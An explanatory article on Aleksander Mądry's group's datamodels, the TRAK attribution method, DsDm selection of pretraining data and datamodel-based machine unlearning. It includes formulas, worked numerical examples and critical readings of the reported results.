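# Aleksander Mądry's work on datamodels for choosing training data and for machine unlearning

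## 2022 and 2023: predicting a model's behaviour from its training data

In machine learning, data attribution estimates how a model's training examples affect its outputs. One of its tools, the datamodel, is a function that takes a subset of the training data and predicts what a model trained on that subset would output for one fixed input. The computer scientist Aleksander Mądry and his group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) introduced datamodels in 2022 and a much faster way to estimate them in 2023. In 2024 the group used such predictions to choose pretraining data for language models and to make trained models behave as if they had never been trained on certain examples.

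Mądry is the Cadence Design Systems Professor of Computing at MIT, and his faculty page also lists a leave at OpenAI. He led the team there that assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning, according to CNBC. He resigned in May 2026, and La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reported in October that he was going back. The 2024 papers list his affiliation as MIT, and he is a co-author but not the first author.

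### Turning training into a regression problem

A datamodel predicts what a model would have output had it been trained on different data. Retraining shows this for only one subset of the training data at a time, and a training set of 50,000 images has 2 to the power of 50,000 subsets. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) instead treated the whole process of training and testing as a black box and fitted a simple function to approximate it.

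That function ignores what the examples contain. Its only input is a list of zeros and ones, one entry per training example, marking which examples are in the subset. In a linear datamodel each training example i has one fixed weight wᵢ, and the prediction for a subset S′ is the sum of the weights of its members:

g(S′) = Σ wᵢ, over all examples i in S′

The full version also adds a constant. Including an example raises the output if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The weights apply to only one input, so a second test photograph needs its own set.

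Ilyas and colleagues estimated the weights as follows.

1. Draw a random subset containing a fixed fraction of the training set, for instance half.
2. Train a model from scratch on that subset.
3. Record the model's output on the input of interest. For an image classifier they used the margin, which is the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. It is positive when the classifier is right.
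4. Repeat many thousands of times, then run a linear regression that predicts the recorded margins from the lists of zeros and ones.

They preferred the margin to a record of right or wrong because the margin reflects the model's degree of confidence, and because linear regression is poorly suited to outcomes with only two values. They used a sparse regression called LASSO, which minimises the average squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute weights, that drives most weights to exactly zero. The penalty reflects a guess that each prediction depends on relatively few training examples. Without it, a regression on 300,000 trained models fit new subsets worse than one on 10,000 models with a well-chosen λ. Each trained model can classify every test image, so the same pool of models can be used for all the datamodels, which keeps the computation manageable.

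A toy example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. The test image is a cat, and the four training images are a very similar cat (A), another cat (B), a dog in the same pose (C) and a truck (D). There are six possible subsets of two training images, and a researcher trains one model on each.

| Training subset | Recorded margin | Sum of fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3.2 | 3 |
| A, C | 0.8 | 1 |
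| A, D | 2.0 | 2 |
| B, C | 0.0 | 0 |
| B, D | 0.8 | 1 |
| C, D | −0.8 | −1 |

Least squares (leaving out the penalty and the constant, for simplicity) gives A a weight of 2, B a weight of 1, C a weight of −1 and D a weight of 0. The fit is off by at most 0.2. The weights can also predict the margin for training sets that nobody tried. With all four images, the predicted margin is 2 + 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. Without A, it is 0, which is the boundary between classifying the cat correctly and misclassifying it.

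### How well the sums predict

The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of the training set. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, and a machine with eight processors could train 40,000 a day, so this part would take one machine about a week. Counting the runs with smaller and larger subsets, they trained more than three million networks on CIFAR-10 alone, which nobody could do with a large language model.

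To check the predictions, Mądry and his colleagues took new random halves of the training set, trained 100 networks on each and averaged the margins. The correlation between predicted and actual averages was above 0.99. This correlation pools all the test images, so some of it must come from easy images having high margins whichever half is used. But the linear relation also held for the few individual images they plotted.

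Random halves are also the easiest test, since the regression was fitted to random halves. In a harder test, Ilyas and colleagues used several different rules to pick between 10 and 1,280 images that seemed to matter for a given prediction. They removed those images and compared the predicted change in margin with the change after retraining. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on Functional Map of the World, a collection of satellite photographs. This result supports the later work more strongly than the test on random halves does, because selecting or deleting data produces subsets that are far from random.

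The same method showed that a single prediction can depend on a small share of the training data. For about half of a sample of 300 test images, the datamodels identified 250 or fewer training images (at most 0.5% of the training set) whose removal should make the classifier mislabel the test image. Retraining without the identified images confirmed the error for over 90% of the sample.

Another early use was finding similar images. The training images with the largest weights, positive or negative, tend to look like the test image, though those with negative weights usually belong to a different class. Comparing these images with the test image uncovers train-test leakage, where a test image has a near-copy in the training set, making the test easier than it should be. Ilyas and colleagues showed crowd workers each CIFAR-10 test image beside its ten highest-weighted training images. For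 roughly 10% of the test set, more than half of the workers judged that at least one of the ten came from the same scene. The satellite photographs carry coordinates, so the researchers could measure leakage in miles. They found more of it using datamodel weights than with the usual method of comparing images by a network's internal features.

### TRAK: a few models instead of thousands

Influence functions, an older tool from robust statistics, avoid retraining by estimating how an output would change if one training example counted for very slightly more. The estimate requires only one trained model. Up to a sign, it is the product of the gradient of the output (how fast the output changes as each of the model's parameters changes), the inverse of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss), and the gradient of the loss on the training example. It is accurate for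 linear models but can be poor for deep networks.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed the linear datamodeling score to compare such methods. Any attribution method gives each training example a number, and the sum of those numbers over a subset predicts the output of a model trained on that subset, as with a linear datamodel. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs for one test input across many random subsets, averaged over test inputs. A perfect method scores 1, and random numbers score about 0. Park and colleagues used 2,000 test inputs and 100 random halves of the training set, training five models on each half to average out chance.

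Their own method, TRAK, reduces a deep network to logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. It then applies a statistical formula from 1981 that uses one fitted logistic regression model to estimate how its output would differ without a given training example.

1. Linearize the model. Write f(z; θ) for the network's output on an example z, where θ stands for the network's parameters. For a classifier f is log(p/(1 − p)), with p the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Near the trained parameters θ*, replace f by its tangent, f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*) · (θ − θ*), where ∇f is the gradient of f with respect to θ.
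2. Treat training as logistic regression. In the tangent version the parameters enter only linearly, and the gradient of each example plays the part that its features would play in an ordinary regression.
3. Shrink the gradients. Each has as many entries as the network has parameters, which can mean billions. Multiplying by a random matrix P cuts each gradient to k numbers, from 1,000 to 20,000 in the experiments, and roughly preserves the inner products between gradients. The regression needs nothing else from them.
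4. Apply the influence formula to the shrunken gradients.
5. Average over several models, each trained on a different random subset. Two networks with the same data and different random seeds can behave differently, and no training example explains that difference.

For a single model, step 4 gives

τ(z) = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

Here z is the example of interest, and τ(z) is a row of n scores, one for each training example. φ(z) = Pᵀ∇f(z; θ*) is the shrunken gradient of z, and Φ is a table with n rows and k columns, where each row is the shrunken gradient of one training example. The superscript ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse. Q is a square table with zeros off the diagonal. Its i-th diagonal entry is 1 − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct class of training example i.

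For one training example zᵢ, the score is φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(zᵢ) multiplied by (1 − pᵢ). The first factor is large when z and zᵢ pull the parameters in the same direction, after a correction for directions that are common across the training set. The second is large when the model has not yet fitted zᵢ well, so an example that the model classifies with near certainty gets a score near zero. One can also derive this formula from influence functions by replacing the Hessian with a better-behaved approximation. With several models, TRAK averages Q and the rest of the formula separately and then multiplies the two averages. For tasks with many classes, a last step shrinks every score towards zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero, much as the LASSO penalty does.

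Park and colleagues compared computing time and score on several tasks. In the table below, QNLI is a language task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and ImageNet is a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The times are for a single graphics processor.

| Task | Method | Models trained | Minutes | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 20 | 20 | 0.27 |
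| CIFAR-10 | Datamodels by regression | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.20 |
| QNLI | TRAK | 10 | 640 | 0.42 |
| QNLI | Datamodels by regression | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | TRAK | 100 | 2,920 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet | Datamodels by regression | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.14 |

Standard influence functions scored 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and would have taken 20,000 minutes. TRAK looks more accurate and faster than regression here, but only because regression was given a modest number of models. With many more, regression can become more accurate than TRAK, whose estimates include the error of the tangent approximation. Even with 100 models, TRAK's scores on CIFAR-10 have a correlation of only 0.26 with the datamodel weights.

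A score of 0.27 is also far below 1 and the earlier 0.99. The newer score measures how well a method ranks training subsets for one image at a time, so it isn't raised by some images being easier than others, and the real differences between subsets are small and noisy. Weak predictions of this kind can still be useful when many are used together. With 100 models, TRAK was about as good at finding fragile CIFAR-10 predictions as regression with 50,000 models.

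TRAK also made attribution computationally practical for language models. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, mT5-small, on short texts that state facts, then retrained it without the texts that had the highest TRAK scores for a set of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell by 34%, compared with 12% when they instead removed the texts that state the answers. An ordinary text search was much better than TRAK at finding the texts that state the answer, but the retraining results suggest that the model often learned the answer from other texts.

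### What a sum of weights leaves out

Adding up fixed weights assumes that an example has the same effect whatever else is in the training set. Ilyas and colleagues admitted they had very little justification for this assumption beyond the fact that it worked. Park and colleagues noted that most other attribution methods, including influence functions, also make it, explicitly or implicitly.

A linear datamodel cannot fully capture the effect of duplicates. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that two training images are exact copies, and that including either one raises the margin on some test image by 1, while adding the second has no further effect. No pair of fixed weights can reproduce this, because each weight would have to be 1 and so would their sum. If the random subsets are small and rarely contain both copies, the regression gives each copy a weight close to 1, so the predicted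 effect of the pair is close to 2. If each copy appears in half of the subsets, independently of the other, each gets a weight of 0.5. If the subsets are nearly the whole training set, each weight falls towards 0, because the other copy is almost always present and adding a second rarely changes the margin.

Ilyas and colleagues give the example of photographs of planes against blue skies, each of which may get very little weight even though together they matter a lot. Smaller subsets bring out the effect of large groups but blur the effect of a few rare images, so no single size is right. Park and colleagues trained each of TRAK's models on a different random subset partly to handle duplicates better. This changes how much credit each copy gets, but it can't make the credit depend on whether the other copy is present.

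Examples that work only in combination cause the opposite problem. A model might learn from one text that the largest pyramid is in Giza and from another that Giza is in Egypt, and need both to say which country the pyramid is in. A linear datamodel gives each text a separate weight, so it wrongly predicts that either text alone would help somewhat.

Anyone who ranks training examples by weight will rate the second copy of a useful text as highly as the first.

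## January 2024: choosing pretraining data for language models

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over billions of words of text. Most of the text comes from crawls of the web, and developers filter out what looks like rubbish. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish raw web pages from a curated mix of Wikipedia, books and web articles popular on Reddit, then kept mainly the pages it classified as curated text (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). Google did much the same for PaLM.

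Filters that choose pretraining text for its resemblance to a good source assume that text people consider good is also good to train on. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) tested this assumption in *DsDm* and found that models trained on text chosen this way often did no better than models trained on random text, and sometimes did worse. Their alternative, dataset selection with datamodels (DsDm), keeps the training examples that datamodels predict will most reduce a model's loss on chosen target tasks, regardless of how the text looks.

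### The two similarity filters

Engstrom's team compared DsDm with two existing filters. The first, which they call Classifier, is the method used to filter GPT-3's training data. A simple classifier scores each text from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles the target text. The filter keeps the text if a random number exceeds one minus the score, so it also keeps a few low-scoring texts, which add variety.

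The second is DSIR (data selection with importance resampling), from Xie, Santurkar and colleagues' *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (2023). It counts the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each text, and uses these counts to estimate how probable the text would be in the target source and in the raw crawl. It then draws texts at random, with chances proportional to the ratio of the first probability to the second, so that the selection has roughly the same word frequencies as the target.

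Xie and colleagues found that DSIR beat random selection by 2 to 2.5% on GLUE, a set of language understanding tests, when the target was Wikipedia and books. They used models that fill in blanked-out words and fine-tuned them before testing. Engstrom's team trained models that predict the next token and tested them without fine-tuning, which may be part of why they found no such gain.

### From a search to a sorted list

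Let S be a subset of k examples from a pool of candidate text, and let A(S) be the model that comes out of training on S. Let ℓ(x; A(S)) be that model's loss on a target sample x, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The best selection is the subset S of size k that minimises

L(S) = E[ℓ(x; A(S))]

where E is the average over samples x from the target tasks and over the randomness of training. Finding the best subset by retraining would take one run for every possible subset.

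Engstrom and colleagues therefore replaced the true loss with the prediction of a linear datamodel. Write wᵢⱼ for the weight of candidate example i in the datamodel of target sample xⱼ. Averaging the predicted losses over m target samples gives

L̂(S) = (1/m) Σⱼ Σᵢ wᵢⱼ = Σᵢ w̄ᵢ, over all examples i in S and all target samples j

where w̄ᵢ is the average of example i's weights across the target samples. Because the weights are fixed, the subset with the lowest predicted loss is simply the k examples with the lowest averages, and an impossible search becomes a matter of sorting a list.

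In an invented example, text A changes the predicted loss by −0.4 on one target question and by +0.2 on another, while text B changes it by −0.2 on both. B ranks higher because its average change is −0.2, compared with −0.1 for A, even though A lowers the predicted loss more on the first question.

### Scoring 217 million chunks of web text

The pool was the English part of C4, a standard cleaned-up web crawl. Engstrom's team joined its documents end to end and cut them into about 217 million chunks of 1,024 tokens (3,000 to 6,000 characters) each. They estimated the weights with TRAK.

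1. Train four proxy models, each with 125 million parameters, on a random 38% of the pool.
2. For each proxy model, compute the gradient of every chunk in the pool, and shrink it by random projection from 125 million numbers to 16,384.
3. Compute and shrink the gradient of every target sample in the same way. There were roughly 30,000 target samples.
4. Put the shrunken gradients into the TRAK formula, averaging its terms over the four models. This gives each chunk a weight for each target sample.
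5. Average each chunk's weights over the samples of the target task (or mix of tasks), and keep the best k chunks.

The team applied TRAK to text by treating the prediction of each next token as a classification problem. They added up TRAK's usual output, log(p/(1 − p)), over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. This sum rises as the loss falls.

### Training for one task at a time

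The first experiment tested whether the selected data really lowered the loss on the target task. It used four tasks:

- LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage from a novel
- SQuAD, with questions about passages from Wikipedia
- Jeopardy, with trivia clues from the television quiz
- CS-Algorithms, with small puzzles such as checking whether brackets match

Engstrom and colleagues divided each task's samples into two parts and used one to select data and the other to test the resulting model. They also checked the test samples for overlap with C4 and removed the six overlapping samples they found, all in LAMBADA.

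For each task and method, they trained 125M-parameter models on selections of different sizes. The total number of training tokens stayed the same, so models trained on smaller selections made more passes over the same text. The main text gives this total as 6 billion tokens, but the table of training settings gives 26 billion, which fits the compute comparison below. They scored the models by the log-probability of the correct answer. Accuracy gave similar rankings but was noisier, because models this small rarely get a Jeopardy clue right.

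DsDm gave the best results on all four tasks. Small models trained on its selections matched or beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on random data with ten times the compute. Performance fell as the selection grew, as expected if the ranking is sound, because a larger selection includes lower-ranked data. The two similarity filters performed about as well as DsDm on LAMBADA, but no better than random selection on SQuAD and CS-Algorithms. Engstrom's team suggest that LAMBADA was easier for the filters because it is the only one of the four tasks without instructions, and counts of words and word pairs may not capture how instructions define a task.

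The experiment strongly supports the datamodels, but it is weaker evidence of a tenfold saving, because each model had been prepared for a single task and was compared with a general model. The proxy models were also the same size as the models being tested, so the results did not yet depend on predictions carrying over from small models to large ones.

The text that DsDm ranked as most helpful was often strange. For SQuAD, the similarity filters selected polished writing, such as a history of the Greek Old Testament and an account of how the Soviet leadership made decisions. DsDm's top chunks included a rambling advertisement for leather sofas and a dictionary entry for "adventurer" followed by lines of nonsense. Both somewhat resemble a question and answer. It is harder to see how one of the top chunks for Jeopardy would help with that task, since it repeats "ireland's national flower photo"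 over and over.

Surprisingly, some of the chunks that DsDm rated worst for SQuAD contained questions and answers, including an interview transcript. A model that Engstrom's team trained on the worst-rated chunks did much worse than one trained on random chunks. The team compares such text to mislabelled examples in ordinary classification, and conjectures that leaving it out explains part of DsDm's success.

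The LAMBADA excerpts are more puzzling. The excerpts DSIR ranked highest were scenes from amateur fiction, much like the passages in the task, and similar scenes were among those DsDm ranked lowest. Yet the two methods produced about equally good models. The paper prints only three excerpts from each end of each ranking, too few to explain this.

### Fifteen benchmarks

Developers usually want a model that is good at tasks they haven't thought of yet. In the second experiment, Engstrom and colleagues chose data for an equal mix of SQuAD, Jeopardy and LAMBADA, then tested the models on 15 other benchmarks. (They had meant to include Jeopardy's "Word Origins" questions among the tests, but decided that these were too close to a target task.)

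They trained models with 125M, 356M, 760M and 1.3B parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that gives close to the best model for a given amount of compute. For every model size, the datamodel weights came from the 125M proxy models. Classifier and DSIR selected text resembling Wikipedia, books and popular web pages, as their inventors had recommended. Another method, SemDeDup, removed chunks with similar meanings. Models trained on data from DsDm, Classifier or DSIR made four passes over it, so the 1.3B models used only about 3% of the pool. The random and SemDeDup models made one pass over their data.

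At 1.3B parameters, DsDm averaged 38.3% across the benchmarks, compared with 36.3% for random selection. The other methods scored close to random selection or below it, with SemDeDup at 36.4%, Classifier at 35.6% and DSIR at 35.2%. To measure the gain in terms of compute, the team trained a 1.8B-parameter model on randomly selected data with twice the compute of the 1.3B runs. It also averaged 38.3%, so the paper's headline result is a compute multiplier of 2.

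The average hides a large difference between the two models. The table gives the mean accuracy for each group of three benchmarks, in percent.

| Benchmark group | Random, 1.3B | DsDm, 1.3B | Random, 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 54.8 | 54.4 | 56.4 |
| Language understanding | 61.2 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 27.1 | 33.0 | 29.3 |
| Symbolic problem solving | 9.0 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
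| World knowledge | 29.7 | 34.3 | 35.4 |
| All 15 benchmarks | 36.3 | 38.3 | 38.3 |

DsDm's entire gain over random data came from the reading comprehension and world knowledge benchmarks. On the other nine benchmarks taken together, it did very slightly worse than random data. The two groups that improved are the most similar to the target tasks, since SQuAD tests reading comprehension and Jeopardy tests world knowledge. Accuracy on NewsQA, which asks questions about news articles, rose from 7.5% with random data to 15.6% with DsDm. On HellaSwag, where the model picks a sensible ending for a description, accuracy fell from 44.9% to 42.3%, while the 1.8B model reached 50.1%.

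Engstrom and colleagues write that in both groups of benchmarks that improved, DsDm consistently matched or beat a model trained with twice the compute. This is true for reading comprehension, but on one world knowledge benchmark, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia, DsDm scored 48.1%, below the 1.8B model's 53.6%.

The team also varied the target tasks, using 760M-parameter models. Targeting SQuAD alone helped reading comprehension most, and targeting Jeopardy alone helped world knowledge most. Targeting LAMBADA alone reduced world knowledge below the level reached with random selection. Targeting all three gave the best overall average. Results therefore depend heavily on the choice of targets, and "unseen" tasks benefit to the extent that whoever chose the targets anticipated them. The team warns that the targets must be diverse enough to cover the problems the model will later be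 used for.

DsDm's targets were closer to the benchmarks than Wikipedia and books are, but that alone can't explain its better results. When the researchers gave Classifier and DSIR the same three tasks as targets, neither filter beat random selection.

This control is evidence against two rather crude measures of similarity, but other measures have since done better. *DataComp-LM* (2024) got its best results with a simple classifier that selected text resembling instructions and plain-language explanations. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used a neural network's representation of meaning to choose text similar to benchmark questions, and reported a compute multiplier of 2.1 over *DataComp-LM*'s filtered dataset.

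### What the selection cost

The multiplier of 2 covers only the compute for training the final model. Engstrom and colleagues report the compute for selecting data separately, in forward-backward passes. Each pass runs a chunk through a model and computes the gradient. Training the four proxy models took 4 × 82 million passes, and computing the gradients of the whole pool took another 4 × 217 million. The target samples added almost nothing, so the total is about 1.2 billion passes.

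Choosing the data took more than four times as much compute as training the 1.3B model on it, according to a rough calculation from the paper's figures. The comparison itself isn't in the paper. By the paper's rule of thumb, a pass takes 6 floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter per token. For a 125M model and a chunk of 1,024 tokens, that is about 7.7 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, so 1.2 billion passes take about 9.2 × 10²⁰. The 1.3B training run took 2.0 × 10²⁰. Someone who wanted only one model with an average of 38.3% would have used far less compute by training the 1.8B model on random data, which took 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in all.

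Selection saves more compute with larger models, because scoring the pool takes a fixed amount of compute while training takes more as models grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOPs. With a multiplier of 2, random data would need twice that compute, so selection saves 120N² FLOPs. This equals the 9.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs used for selection when N ≈ 2.8 billion. For a model with 7 billion parameters, selection would add only about 16% to the training compute. Both figures assume that the multiplier stays at 2 for models larger than any in the experiments, with weights from the same tiny proxies. It was still unclear how far small proxies could be trusted, a question that *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) later examined.

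The break-even model is about 22 times the size of the proxies. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) counted the compute used for selection in a similar way for fine-tuning, where datasets are much smaller. They found that gradient-based selection made the best use of compute only when the trained model was about ten times the size of the model that selected the data.

Engstrom and colleagues say their method takes relatively little compute because a developer has to run it only once. A developer who stores the shrunken gradients can reuse them for later models, and a new target task requires gradients only for its own samples. Stored at two bytes per number, the gradients would fill about 28 terabytes, which is manageable for a laboratory that trains language models. By the same arithmetic as before, five training runs at 1.3B parameters would save as much compute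 as the method uses. This is a good argument for a developer who trains many models on one collection of text, but new text needs new gradients. The team also hadn't tried to reduce the compute, for instance by using fewer proxy models. However, counting passes somewhat understates the work involved, because computing a separate gradient for every chunk is slower in practice than computing the average gradient of a batch, as ordinary training does.

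### A suggestion about alignment

The target in the selection rule doesn't have to be a test of ability. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that developers could use the rule to make models fairer, to improve them in languages with little text online, or to align them with human preferences during pretraining. Alignment work usually starts after pretraining, when developers train the model further on examples or ratings of good behaviour. With DsDm, developers would use samples of the desired behaviour as the target task and keep the web text that makes such behaviour more likely.

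The team did not test this, and the very small models that supply the gradients may be too weak to show the behaviour. Other researchers have since found some support for the general idea without using datamodels. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models pretrained on more text that portrayed AI positively scored better on tests of alignment, and the improvement persisted after further training.

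## October 2024: unlearning by imitating a model that was never trained

DsDm uses datamodels to choose training data for a future model. Datamodels can also estimate how an existing model would behave without some of its training examples, which is useful for machine unlearning. A developer may need to remove examples because someone has invoked the European Union's right to be forgotten, or because they turn out to be poisoned or copyrighted.

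The developer splits the training set S into a forget set S_F, the data to unlearn, and a retain set S_R, the rest. Retraining from scratch on the retain set solves the problem and gives an oracle model, but takes about as much compute as the original training. An unlearning algorithm U starts from the trained model and tries to reach an equivalent result with less compute.

Training is partly random, so two oracle models also differ from each other, and the formal definitions compare probability distributions over models. With A(S) again standing for the model trained on S, unlearning is exact if U(A(S), S_F) has the same distribution as A(S_R). It is approximate, with tolerances ε and δ, if for every set O of possible models

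Pr[U(A(S), S_F) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S_R) ∈ O] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, for example, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Fast algorithms with such guarantees exist for simple models whose loss is convex (bowl-shaped). For deep networks, methods with guarantees tend to lower accuracy or require changes to the original training, so most researchers fine-tune the trained model by rules of thumb and then test the result.

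### Nobody knows where the loss should end up

Continuing to train a deep network on the retain set barely changes its predictions on the forget set, because the network already fits both sets. Many methods therefore use gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step to raise the loss on the forget set. SCRUB, the strongest earlier method in demanding tests, pushes the model's output probabilities away from the original model's on the forget set while keeping them close on the retain set.

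Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call the trouble with this approach the missing targets problem. The loss on a forgotten example should rise only to its value under an oracle model, but that value differs between examples and nobody knows it without retraining. If a forgotten photograph has a near-copy in the retain set, an oracle would still classify it easily, so its loss should hardly move. The loss on a very unusual photograph might need to rise a lot. When Georgiev and colleagues tracked SCRUB over ten passes through the data, the model's outputs on many forgotten images came close to the oracle's and then moved away, at different times for different images, so no single stopping point suits them all.

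Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) proved in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that raising the loss on a randomly chosen forget set is usually the wrong goal. An oracle has never trained on the forgotten examples, so they are equivalent to test examples for it. The probability that its accuracy on the forget set differs from its test accuracy by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), where n is the size of the forget set. For 1,000 random images and a gap of five percentage points, this bound is about 1.3%. A method that drives accuracy on those images far below test accuracy has therefore moved the model away from the oracle. In a simplified logistic regression, they also found cases where combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set moves the model away from the oracle, so leaving the model unchanged would be better.

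### Three steps to a target

*Attribute-to-Delete* is by Kristian Georgiev, Roy Rinberg, Sung Min Park and Shivam Garg, who contributed equally, and Andrew Ilyas, Mądry and Seth Neel. They first imagined that the developer could query an oracle model. Their Oracle Matching algorithm fine-tunes the trained model on the forget set and a random sample of the retain set, minimising the squared difference between its outputs and the oracle's. Every example now has a target, so training for longer shouldn't cause overshooting.

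A developer with an oracle wouldn't need to unlearn anything, of course. The second step, DM-Direct, replaces the oracle's outputs with predictions from linear datamodels. A datamodel's prediction for the retain set is the sum of all its weights minus the weights of the forget set. The first part predicts the output of a model trained on everything, and the developer already has such a model and can simply run it. This gives

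h(x) = f(x) − Σ βᵢ(x), over all examples i in the forget set

where f(x) is the trained model's output on input x and βᵢ(x) is the weight of training example i in the datamodel for x.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trained model classifies a photograph with a margin of 5.0, and that the forget set contains three images with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 for that photograph. The weights add up to 1.5, so the predicted oracle margin is 3.5. (In the experiments, Georgiev's team fitted a separate datamodel for the raw score of each class, and the margin follows from those scores.)

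DM-Direct corrects outputs but leaves the model unchanged. A developer who relied on it would have to keep the original model, which privacy rules may forbid, and compute a new datamodel for every new input. Datamodel Matching (DMM) therefore adds a third step, running Oracle Matching with the predictions h(x) as targets. In the example, the loss is the squared distance from 3.5, so it falls from 2.25 at the starting margin of 5.0 to 0 at 3.5. If the margin dropped to 2.0, the loss would be 2.25 again and fine-tuning would push the margin back up.

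### Measuring the distance to an oracle

In U-LiRA, a test that Jamie Hayes and colleagues published earlier in 2024, an adversary sees a model's margin on an image and guesses whether the model unlearned that image or never trained on it. After perfect unlearning, the adversary is right half the time. But a model reduced to random guessing also passes, because it treats both kinds of image alike. Georgiev's team showed that gradient ascent could get a nearly perfect U-LiRA score by giving up 20% of the model's accuracy on new images.

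They proposed the KL divergence of margins (KLoM) instead, which compares unlearned models with oracles directly. For each image they recorded the margins of 100 oracle models and 100 unlearned models and sorted each group into a histogram. If pᵦ is the share of oracle margins in bin b and qᵦ the share of unlearned margins, then

KLoM = Σ pᵦ log(pᵦ / qᵦ), over all bins b

The KLoM score is 0 when the histograms match. It can't exceed about 12, because the researchers assign a small probability to empty bins. A ruined model gets a high score because its margins differ greatly from an oracle's. KLoM needs about 100 unlearning runs, while U-LiRA usually needs about 2,000. KLoM works for forget sets of similar images as well as random ones.

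Georgiev and colleagues build their histograms by clipping margins to between −100 and 100 and using 20 bins, but they don't give the bins' width. If the bins divided that range evenly, each would be 10 wide, and margins of 5.0 and 3.5 would fall in the same bin.

Other researchers have since adopted KLoM or a similar measure. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used it with the same kinds of forget sets and confirmed that gradient ascent mostly either leaves the model nearly unchanged or breaks it. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) applied it to a larger network, ResNet-50, on 100 classes of images, but with only 10 models per group, so its histograms are rough. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) also measures the divergence from a retrained oracle, and counts forget-set accuracy as an error whether it is too low or too high.

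### Results on image classifiers

The CIFAR-10 tests used a small network, ResNet-9, and nine forget sets. Three were random, with 10, 100 and either 500 or 1,000 images (the paper lists both figures for the largest). The other six contained 10 to 500 related images, such as dogs facing the same way. Georgiev and colleagues found these groups using the datamodel weights, which might favour a method built on those weights. The second dataset, Living-17, avoids this problem. It is a subset of ImageNet that merges the original classes into 17 broader ones, and two of its three forget sets were 200 images from a single original class. The tests on it used a ResNet-18.

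Oracle Matching came close to the oracles with less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. Retraining for part of the usual time needed more than 60% of that compute to do as well on the forget set. DMM, which uses predicted targets, did nearly as well as Oracle Matching with real ones, and clearly better than gradient ascent, gradient descent on the retain set, or SCRUB. These comparisons used the 95th percentile of KLoM because an average can hide poor results on a few images. The researchers tuned the older methods separately for each forget set but used the same learning rate for DMM throughout.

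The older methods often ended up further from the oracles than the original model was. On one set of 100 similar CIFAR-10 images, SCRUB's accuracy on new images fell to 82.0%, compared with 88.5% for the oracles and 89.9% for DMM. DMM was 0.9 to 1.5 points more accurate than the oracles on all nine sets. An exact imitation would have matched the oracles' accuracy, and the paper does not explain the gap.

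DMM's largest errors were on the retain set. Georgiev and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning was undoing some of the original model's overfitting, or excessive confidence on its training images. In the conference version, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2025) tested this by training the Living-17 models with randomly cropped and flipped images, which reduces overfitting. Oracle Matching's 95th-percentile KLoM on the retain set fell from 2.88 to 0.62.

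### Which parts matter

An image's weight in its own datamodel measures how much the model has memorised it. For random forget sets, DM-Direct worked equally well with these weights alone. For sets of similar images, it did much worse without the weights that link different images, because removing one image of a dog affects the predictions for the other dog images. Real deletion requests probably involve related examples more often than random ones, so this result is good evidence that unlearning needs the full datamodels.

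But the datamodels don't have to be very accurate. The main experiments used 20,000 networks to fit the weights, but 1,000 were enough for effective unlearning. As the number of networks rose from 1,000 to 40,000, the linear datamodeling score kept improving while KLoM began to level off. Georgiev's team suggest this is because the score tests predictions for random halves of the training set, whereas unlearning only requires predicting the effect of removing a few examples. Replacing regression with TRAK made the results worse, but they were still better than those of every earlier method.

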